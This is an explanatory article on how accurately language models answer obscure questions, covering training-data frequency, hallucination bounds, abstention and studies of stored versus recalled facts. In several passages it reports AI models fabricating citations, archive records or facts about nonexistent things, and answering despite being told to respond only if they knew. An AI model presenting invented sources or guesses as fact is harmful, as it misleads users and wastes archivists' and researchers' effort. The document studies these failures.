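# How reliable language models are when asked for obscure, niche or unusual answers

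## What it means to ask a model for a rare answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, following statistical patterns in the very large body of text it was trained on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. People often ask them for something unusual, such as a little-known novel, an uncommon diagnosis or a software package that few programmers have heard of. Whether the answer deserves trust depends on how often the relevant facts appear in the training text and on exactly what the user wants, because "give me something rare" can mean several different things.

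### Common and rare things in training text

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Developers train a model to predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. This first stage of training is called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a probability distribution over text, in which some strings are likely and most are not. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights alone, without searching or reading a document.

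Some things appear in text far more often than others. London comes up constantly, while Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, hardly ever does, to use two examples from *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026). Zipf's law describes the pattern. If things are ranked by how often they appear, the frequency of the one at rank k is roughly proportional to 1/k^α, where α sets how steeply the curve falls. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimated α at 1.23 for 65,026 scholarly concepts in OpenAlex, an open index of research publications. With that exponent, the tenth concept appears about one-seventeenth as often as the first, and the thousandth about one five-thousandth as often. The top hundred concepts would account for about three quarters of the total. A single exponent doesn't fit all the real data equally well. The same paper found an exponent near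 1 among broad fields and between 3 and 4 among niche topics, where frequencies drop off much faster.

Most items are infrequent and form the long tail of the distribution, while the few frequent ones form its head. *Beyond Questions* (2026) separates niche entities from popular ones by the number of statements recorded about them in Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers maintain. In a random sample of Wikidata entries, 62% had fewer than 20 statements and only the top 5% had 50 or more.

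Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. One method keeps only a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and another keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, points out that the correct token for a rare fact can be among those discarded.

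A fact that is rare in the training text can still be a probable answer, because the probability depends on the question. "What nationality is the cartoonist Doğan Güzel?" makes "Turkish" a likely answer, if only because of the name, while "Name a cartoonist" barely raises the probability of "Doğan Güzel".

### Three different requests

People who want a rare answer may be making any of these requests:

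- a question with an obscure answer, such as "What was the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation?"
- a request for rare options, such as "Name five lesser-known Scala libraries for reading spreadsheets" (Scala is a programming language)
- a request for an unusual idea, such as "Suggest a slogan for my bakery that nobody else would think of"

For a question with an obscure answer, reliability means being correct. The question has one right answer that somebody could look up, and accuracy generally falls as the subject gets rarer in the training text. Researchers tend to define these questions by how rare their subject is. *RPDR* (2026) counts a question as long-tail if f(e) ≤ τ, where f(e) is the frequency of the entity the question is about and τ is a threshold that the researchers choose. This definition is convenient, but it leaves out obscure facts about famous subjects, such as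 the name of a president's piano teacher. Users don't need to write "obscure" in the prompt, and often they don't know the question is hard.

A request for rare options has many acceptable answers, but each item listed must exist, fit the description and be uncommon. A list of Scala libraries, for example, can fail by including one that doesn't exist, one that does something other than what was requested, or one that every Scala programmer already uses. Existing scoring schemes cover only some of these requirements. Smith and colleagues score a model's scholarly references by multiplying authenticity by relevance, so a real paper on the wrong subject gets zero. They asked for relevant papers, not little-known ones, so their score has no term for rarity. Adding one would need care, because an invented library would get full marks on a test of obscurity alone. Asking for obscurity also tends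 to raise the share of invented items.

A model asked for an unusual idea, such as a bakery slogan, can fail by giving one that is stale or one that is original but unsuitable for a bakery. The slogan can't be false in the way a dissertation title can. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) note in *Creative Priming* that most definitions of creativity require an idea to be both novel and good. For language models, they measure these as a response's distance from a reference set of other responses and its quality. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which concerns marketing, treats novelty without fit as noise.

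"Novel" still needs a reference point. Albalak and colleagues borrow the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever produced them and ideas that are new in human history. They use newness to the model, because nobody can check a slogan against everything anyone has ever thought of, and they argue that the gap between the two is shrinking as models are trained on more text. That may be so, but a bakery owner needs a third kind of newness, a slogan that differs from the one the bakery across the road got from the same chatbot. Variety across repeated answers matters here as much as the quality of any one of them, and both works include it in their definitions.

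Real prompts mix these requests. A user who writes "Suggest an unusual research question and cite three little-known papers on it" is asking for both an idea and rare options, and the model may suggest a fine idea but cite papers that do not exist. A doctor who asks which rare diseases could explain a set of symptoms wants a list, but the list also has to contain the right answer, because the patient usually has one of those diseases.

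### Hallucination, fabrication, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a fluent statement of fact that is false or has no support. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that credits Christopher Nolan with directing *Dune: Part Two*, which Denis Villeneuve directed. Some researchers, including Kalai and colleagues, also include answers that conflict with the prompt itself, such as a wrong count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but for rare answers the errors that matter are mostly about the world outside the prompt.

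A fabrication is a hallucination in which the thing named does not exist. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article on customer data, with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The journal is real, and two of the surnames and part of the title match genuine publications, but the article does not exist. Another example in the paper has the correct title, year and first author of a real machine-learning paper but the wrong venue. This is a hallucination but not a fabrication, because the paper exists and a reader can find it by searching for the title.

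Confirming that a source is fabricated can take a lot of work. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large historical archive, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, documents and whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* lists a "Journal of International Relief" among the inventions. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that her staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist. Absence from every catalogue is good evidence that a journal doesn't exist, but cataloguers might simply have missed a single letter in a box.

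Models can abstain, either by saying "I don't know" or by declining to name an answer, so the ICRC notice goes too far when it describes chatbots as unable to indicate that no information exists. But models do not always abstain when they should. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

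Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a mistake loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ, which simplifies to p − τ, so answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so a model that is less than 85% likely to be right does better on average by abstaining. A model that always abstains makes no mistakes but is useless, so researchers report coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, together with the error rate among those answers. A model can also abstain partially when asked for rare options. If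 a user wants five libraries, it can name three real ones and say it has no more to offer.

Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers and eighty are correct, it is well calibrated on those answers. A model can be well calibrated without having the information needed to answer correctly. Suppose it has no information about a stranger's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date is right about 1 time in 365, which matches the model's confidence, so its calibration is perfect. But if it has to name a date, it will almost certainly name a wrong one. Good calibration prevents hallucinations only if the model, or the software around it, abstains when confidence is low.

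### Measuring how rare something is

The most direct measure of rarity is how often something appears in the training text. Few researchers can count this, because most developers keep that text private. One exception is OLMo, a model with fully public training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used 16 large computers for a week to index all 7.4 trillion tokens of that data for *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*.

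Even a complete count is imperfect, partly because names are ambiguous. For example, "us" is an alias of the United States and also a pronoun. Mozafari and colleagues used another model to filter out such aliases, which presumably undercounts anything that people mostly refer to by an ambiguous name. A passage can also mention a person without stating the fact in question. According to *LMEnt* (2025), model performance tracks the number of passages that contain both a question's subject and its answer more closely than it tracks the subject's popularity.

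Without access to the training text, most researchers use Wikipedia page views to estimate how rare a fact is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), for example, treats facts from the least-viewed 20% of pages as rare. Page views reflect what people read, which is only loosely related to what people write, and they keep changing after training ends. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting views at the end of 2024 because a topic such as Greenland may have become popular too late for the training text to reflect it.

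They also compared page views with the real counts using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.76 across 2,000 entities but only 0.10 among the least-mentioned ones, so page views are almost no help in telling which of two obscure things is more obscure. The 0.76 probably overstates how well page views work, because the sample included only the most-mentioned and least-mentioned entities, which are easy to tell apart. Limiting the sample to rare entities also lowers a correlation somewhat by itself, but 0.10 is still very low, and it applies to the part of the range where rare answers are. Page views also can't measure the obscurity of things without a Wikipedia page, which must include a great many software libraries.

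The number of statements in Wikidata is another common stand-in. It measures how thoroughly volunteers have documented something, which varies by subject, so Draetta and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each category. They set aside the most-documented 20% of entities, which hold about 80% of the statements, and treat the rest as candidates for the tail. To qualify, a candidate must also have a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many other facts point to an entity. This count is higher for things like large cities, which are the answer to many questions.

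*KGHaluBench* (2026) combines statements with page views, links and page length, and weights each type of entity by how well models score on questions about it. The weighting is sensible for predicting how hard a question will be, but it makes the result partly a measure of model performance, so it cannot be used as independent evidence that rarity causes the errors.

Researchers usually judge how rare an academic paper is by its citation count. Niimi does this on the assumption that a highly cited paper's details appear many times in the training text. New papers have few citations even when people discuss them widely online. Smith and colleagues, who rely on OpenAlex, note that it undercounts books and grey literature (reports and other documents outside commercial publishing). For whole topics they count publications, but a high count can mean either that a few facts appear very often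 or that the topic has many facts that are each rare. In research on recommendation software, *RRCM* (2026) uses the 20% of books on the reading site Goodreads with the fewest user interactions.

These measures can give different results for the same item, and the survey by Badhe and colleagues finds no single agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. The survey treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and sorts the tail into four overlapping kinds: linguistic (languages and dialects with little text online), cultural (events and customs from regions with a small digital presence), specialised (rare diseases, local court rules) and temporal. The temporal kind fits oddly with the others because it includes both history that few people now write about and anything that happened after the training text ends. A model's weights may therefore contain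 nothing about last month's election, even if it is the most famous event in the country.

Specialised knowledge raises a similar difficulty. Badhe and colleagues observe that a fact that is rare on the general web may be foundational in materials science or contract law. A count over web text will therefore label as obscure what a practitioner learned in the first year of training. This hardly matters for a question with one right answer, because the answer doesn't depend on who asks. But when someone asks for rare options, the usefulness of the list can depend on what they already know. A beginner and a programmer with ten years of Scala experience could both ask for "lesser-known" libraries and need entirely different lists.

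## How training frequency limits what a model knows

Language models are more accurate about well-documented subjects than about obscure ones. One reason is that a model learns a fact only weakly if the training text rarely repeats it. Another is that many facts never appear in the training text. A larger model can make better use of weakly learned facts, but it can't supply the missing ones.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

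Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to a given question. They took questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, which comes from a web search log. They then ran entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

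A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and the rest didn't help. Counting documents that mention both names therefore overstates how many contain the answer. Looking for both names was still useful, because among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of mentions of either name alone did not correlate with accuracy.

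The main results came from BLOOM, a family of open models with up to 176 billion parameters (the weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents contained both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Other models and the Natural Questions set showed the same trend. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

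Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at how accurately people had answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest related training documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Rare questions are therefore not harder to answer from a suitable text, though the facts may still be harder to memorise.

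To test cause and effect more directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus called C4. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to any of them, and trained a second model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and made the second model slightly worse overall, so the researchers compared the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

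This is good evidence that repeated exposure causes models to learn common facts. The evidence is less direct for rare facts, since there was little knowledge to remove. A more informative experiment would add documents about obscure subjects and measure how many the model needs to answer correctly.

### How large a model would have to be

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would solve the problem. They ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in five training corpora and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the rankings, which means that information that is obscure in one large scrape of the web tends to be obscure in the others.

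"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" also estimates how far bigger models would help. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Extending that trend to human accuracy gives a model with more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 instead. Neither number deserves much weight as a forecast, because the BLOOM models span only two and a half orders of magnitude in size, and reaching 10^18 means extrapolating across almost seven more.

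A newer estimate is far lower. Smith and colleagues, who asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, fitted a formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of publications on the topic in OpenAlex. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. Its coefficients imply that making a model ten times larger improves its references about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in publications on the topic.

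The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The formula gives 0.91 and 0.56, so it overestimates the score on the rare topic. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that topic, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are less than a ten-thousandth of 10^18.

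The two projections measure different things. A model asked for ten references can list the ones it has learned best, whereas a trivia question fixes the subject. Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated from a single family of models, and later developers changed much more than size. In *Beyond Questions*, which tests how much models can state about randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored below a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion. And according to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts in its test, so many of their remaining errors there are failures to recall stored facts. The quintillion-parameter figure is therefore obsolete, but the gap between common and rare subjects is still wide in a model nine times the size of the largest BLOOM.

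Smith and colleagues suggest that larger models recall more facts because the facts interfere less with one another. A network represents more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the directions representing them overlap. With N effective dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so quadrupling the dimensions halves the overlap. A model recalls a fact correctly if the fact's own signal, which strengthens with repetition in training, exceeds the interference. Less interference therefore lets a larger model recall facts that appeared less often in training. The data fit this account but don't rule out others.

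The papers that models cite correctly tend to be highly cited ones. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations. With 405 billion parameters, the median fell to 806, so the larger model also recalled less famous papers. Only about a tenth of the 215 references from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters could be matched to real works. When asked about political science, that model gave nine references, eight of which named Dahl's *Polyarchy* with varying publication years.

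Rare facts also take up space, because a model usually can't work them out from anything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of an organisation's founding year, which takes about 9 bits to store if it could be any of the roughly 500 years between 1500 and 2025. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the largest BLOOM model could hold almost 40 billion founding years if it held nothing else. Lack of space is therefore probably not the whole problem, though the same weights also have to hold grammar, code and everything else the model has learned.

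### Why facts seen once predict errors

More capacity does not help a model with facts that are absent from its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show how to estimate how often these missing facts should cause errors by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Their result applies to base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into chatbots.

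Suppose the training text contains N statements of people's birthdays, drawn at random from all the birthday statements that people write. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the probability that the next such statement is about someone whose birthday isn't already in the text is roughly the share of the N statements whose subject appears only once.

To see why, we can draw one more statement, making N + 1 in total. The extra statement is about someone new exactly when its subject appears in none of the others, which makes it a one-off. Because the draws are random, it is as likely as any other statement to be a one-off. The chance that it is about someone new therefore equals the expected share of one-offs among N + 1 statements, which is almost the same as the expected share among N. If 20% of the training statements are one-offs, about 20% of future birthday statements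 will be about people who don't appear in the training data.

The model has no information about those people's birthdays, so nearly all its guesses about them will be wrong. It could avoid these errors by only repeating birthdays from its training text, but then it would be poorly calibrated, because it would give those birthdays 100% of its probability when they make up only about 80% of what people write. Kalai and colleagues show that rescaling the probabilities of a model miscalibrated in this way would improve its predictions, so pretraining that works well should remove most of the miscalibration. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays for people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all of those are wrong.

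Kalai and colleagues extended the 2023 argument, which covered text written without a prompt, to questions and to training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". Their proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They show that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice the classifier's. For example, on an equal mix of true and false birthdays, a classifier that rejects every date for people it hasn't seen gets 20% of the true half wrong, which is 10% of the whole test. Doubling that gives a minimum error rate of about 20% again for generated answers.

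The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that appear only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on the amount of data. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples, 18.0% for a hundred million and 19.3% for ten billion. The usual summary, that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear once, is the limit for very large training sets.

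That summary can also mislead because the 20% is a share of statements, not people. If 20 people appear once each and eight celebrities appear ten times each, the people who appear once account for 20% of the 100 statements but 71% of the people. The error rate is weighted the same way, because the theorem assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text, so most of them are about celebrities. Somebody who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate than the bound suggests.

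The predicted errors fall on people the model never saw, not on those who appear once. A model could in principle memorise every birthday it saw, even a single time, and guess only for the rest. Its error rate would then be almost exactly the one-off share, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can achieve this. Real models also fail to memorise many facts they saw, so their error rates can be considerably higher.

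The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary. If a name gives away somebody's nationality, a model can do much better than chance on people it has never seen.
- There are many wrong answers for every right one. For a yes-or-no question E is 1, and the bound drops below zero. The simplest form of the 2023 bound was stricter still: its corresponding term was 300 times the ratio of true facts to false ones, which comes to 82 percentage points for birthdays. It was better suited to facts with vastly more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.
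- No unseen fact is much likelier than the others. This condition is part of the 2023 version. *Innovation* (2026) notes that hallucination is unavoidable for a calibrated model only when the share of unseen facts exceeds an error term, which is larger without such regularity.
- The training text contains no mistakes. This assumption makes the bound cautious, since mistakes in the text would add to the errors.

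Experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* found the predicted relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination, but the strength of that relationship varied a lot with the model and the data. The bound is better for explaining why models get some kinds of fact wrong than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

Training frequency doesn't explain every error about rare things. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, because even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, an institution's website and several indexes. They suggested that models may still invent references because of limited capacity. Smith and colleagues found that larger models correctly recalled less-cited papers, which supports that explanation.

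A chatbot that abstains can have a hallucination rate below the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the sense the theorem uses, because it abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text. Later training can make a chatbot abstain more, although scoring that rewards guessing has the opposite effect. The one-off count measures only what was in the training text, so it doesn't show how often a system that can look up a birthday will get it wrong.

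### Errors and omissions in recent models

A model with little information about an obscure subject can say less or fill the gaps with guesses. Two recent studies of OpenAI's GPT-5 models found both behaviors, in different proportions.

In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They divided each category into three tiers by Wikipedia page views, so that each tier received a third of the views. Views are so concentrated that the top tier contains 81 of the 40,914 rivers with an English Wikipedia page. Another language model split each response into individual facts and checked whether Wikipedia supported them.

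In *Beyond Questions*, Luca Giordano and Simon Razniewski asked models to list everything they knew about a subject as short statements, such as "Dante, birthplace, Florence". They compared each list with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support. Completeness, or recall, is the share of facts extracted from the sources that the model's list covers. To compare results by popularity, they used three groups of 200 subjects, sorted by how many statements Wikidata has about each subject.

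| Model and measure | Rare | Middle | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers: facts supported | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, disasters: facts supported | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, cars: facts supported | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, mixed subjects: precision | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4, mixed subjects: completeness | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

GPT-5 wrote almost as much about obscure subjects as about famous ones. Its responses contained about 27 facts for an obscure river and 30 for a famous one, and about 25 for both obscure and famous disasters. The share that Wikipedia supported fell much further, so the main effect of obscurity was more unsupported claims. The two small models did worse, and Llama's supported share fell from 0.58 for famous rivers to 0.25 for obscure ones.

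GPT-5.4 mainly differed on rare subjects by leaving out more facts. Its completeness was 14.5 percentage points lower for rare subjects than for common ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Its precision was only 3.5 points lower, which could be due to chance with 1,000 sampled statements per group.

The prompts probably account for much of the difference between the studies. *Beyond Questions* used a prompt stating that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more, but a less popular one may have only 5 or 10, and that the model should return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. Braslavski and colleagues asked for ordinary prose, which has a conventional length. Suppose a model can reliably state ten facts about a small river. Its precision is 100% if it lists only those ten, but 37% if it writes a normal encyclopedia-style description with 27 claims,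 17 of which are wrong guesses.

Giordano and Razniewski also tested GPT-5 on 200 random subjects, and the results give some support to this explanation. Its precision was at least 75%, but its overall score implies that it covered only about 9% of the reference facts. They didn't break this result down by popularity, though most of the subjects in the sample are fairly obscure. GPT-5 wrote 27 facts about a little-known river, half of them unsupported, but its answers were short and mostly accurate when the instructions allowed brevity.

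The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because with the same instructions DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell from 0.63 on common subjects to 0.51 on rare ones. A model also has to hold back when the prompt permits it, and models differ greatly in this. Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 made statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. When they raised the suggested number of facts in the prompt, GPT-5.4's completeness rose from 20.7% to 27.4% and its precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%, a fairly modest trade-off.

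More computation before answering can also make a model's answers more complete but less precise. From its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, Claude Opus 4.6's completeness rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at the lowest setting and 15 at the highest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed much less.

Some of the difference comes from how the studies checked facts. A true statement about an obscure river may be marked unsupported because the river's Wikipedia page leaves it out. When Braslavski and colleagues added pages from a Wikipedia search to the evidence, GPT-5's score on rare rivers rose from 0.50 to 0.53, while its score on common rivers fell from 0.74 to 0.66. The gap shrank from 24 points to 13. The score on common rivers may have fallen because the checker was given only the five highest-ranked paragraphs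 for each fact, so less relevant text from the added pages could have displaced useful paragraphs.

River lengths give a check that doesn't depend on choosing paragraphs. GPT-5's typical (root-mean-square) error was 51 km for common rivers and 99 km for rare ones, even though common rivers are generally longer. The comparison had lengths from GPT-5 for only 420 of the 719 rare rivers, compared with 496 from Llama and 507 from Qwen, both smaller models. GPT-5 probably left out some lengths that the smaller models guessed, so there was some omission in this study too.

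Neither study covers the most obscure subjects, such as those without a Wikipedia page. Braslavski and colleagues also excluded short Wikipedia articles because they offered too little to check against. The rare group in *Beyond Questions* consists of subjects with 10 to 19 Wikidata statements and an article of at least 2,000 characters.

### Names that several things share

Models sometimes appear ignorant of rare subjects because the questions are ambiguous. *LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) examined three older tests, including PopQA, which asks short questions about subjects of varying popularity. In these tests, 8–30% of the questions about rare subjects used a name shared by more than one thing. Clarifying which one the name referred to improved accuracy by up to 24.7%.

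Rare things are especially prone to this problem because a name they share with something famous usually refers to the famous thing. English Wikipedia lists eight Colorado Rivers, and a model asked about "the Colorado River" will reasonably answer about the one that runs through the Grand Canyon. If the answer key is for the Argentine river, that answer is marked wrong, though the model may well have answered correctly if the question had specified the river. Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 shared names among the rivers in their source data, compared with 194 among disasters and 169 among car models.

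Ambiguous names can lower scores considerably. If a model could answer half the questions in a test correctly, but 30% of the questions are ambiguous and it always picks the wrong namesake, it will score 35%. Older estimates of how steeply accuracy falls with rarity probably exaggerate the decline somewhat, because ambiguous questions are more common among rare subjects. The same confusion can happen in ordinary use. Adding a country, a date or a profession to an obscure name may be enough to get the right answer.

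## Rare facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model can also get an unambiguous question wrong even though the answer is stored in its weights. In that case it has encoded the fact but failed to recall it, meaning to produce it in reply to an ordinary question. Most accuracy tests can't distinguish failed recall from a missing fact, because both are recorded as a wrong answer. When recent large models get facts from Wikipedia wrong, failed recall is now a more common cause than missing facts, and it affects rare facts much more than popular ones.

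### Separating storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion designed a test that separates the two. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two things, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson. They discarded any fact whose questions had several possible answers, which helped cut the set to 2,150, and had Gemini write ten tasks for each:

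- Two tasks test encoding. One gives the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and has the model continue. The other gives the same text followed by a question.
- Four tasks test recall without the article. Two ask for the band's bassist, and two ask which band Paterson formed. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.
- Four tasks are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

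The researchers collected eight answers per task from each of 13 models, both with and without reasoning first, for about 4.5 million answers in total. A model passes a task if more than half of its answers are correct, leaving out vague answers and refusals. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either encoding task without reasoning, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four recall questions.

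These results put each fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, recalled directly | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, recalled only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not recalled | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
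| Not encoded, known with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but without reasoning, Gemini failed to recall about a quarter of them and GPT-5 about a third. The Gemma model with 1 billion parameters was missing 85% of the facts, while the one with 27 billion was missing 23%. However, the larger model had more facts that it had stored but couldn't recall even with reasoning, at 32% compared with 13%.

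A fact's popularity matters much more for recall than for encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed 20% of pages with facts from the least-viewed 20%. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying these rates gives direct recall of about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. Encoding accounts for about 3 points of that 24-point difference and recall for the other 21. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, the difference in encoding is much larger.

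The definitions make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tasks, both of which provide about a hundred words of helpful context, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it passes all four questions. If success on the four questions were independent, pass rates of about 96% and 89% per question would produce the figures of 84.6% and 63.3%, so the gap on a single question could be as small as 7 points. It is probably larger, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. Still, the 21-point gap measures the difference in how often models pass all four questions, which is a demanding standard of knowledge.

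### Reverse questions

The wording of a question made no detectable difference to recall. None of the 104 comparisons between article-like and everyday phrasing was statistically significant. But the direction of the question did matter. A direct question follows the order of the article, for example by naming a band and asking for its bassist, while a reverse question names the bassist and asks for the band. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

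This is a mild form of a weakness called the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learns that Alice's husband is Bob but can't work out that Bob's wife is Alice. When they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on facts in one direction only, it almost never succeeded in the other. Adding apparently empty sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", raised its success rate to 50%.

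GPT-5's gap is much smaller, probably because many Wikipedia facts appear on the web in both orders. An article about Love and Money mentions Paterson, and a profile of Paterson would mention the band. Obscure facts are less likely to appear in both orders.

Reversing a fact doesn't always produce a fair question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" is not necessarily a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films may have premiered there too, so asking which film did may not have a single answer. Calderon and colleagues' pipeline therefore adds details, such as the director's name, where a reverse question needs them.

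The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

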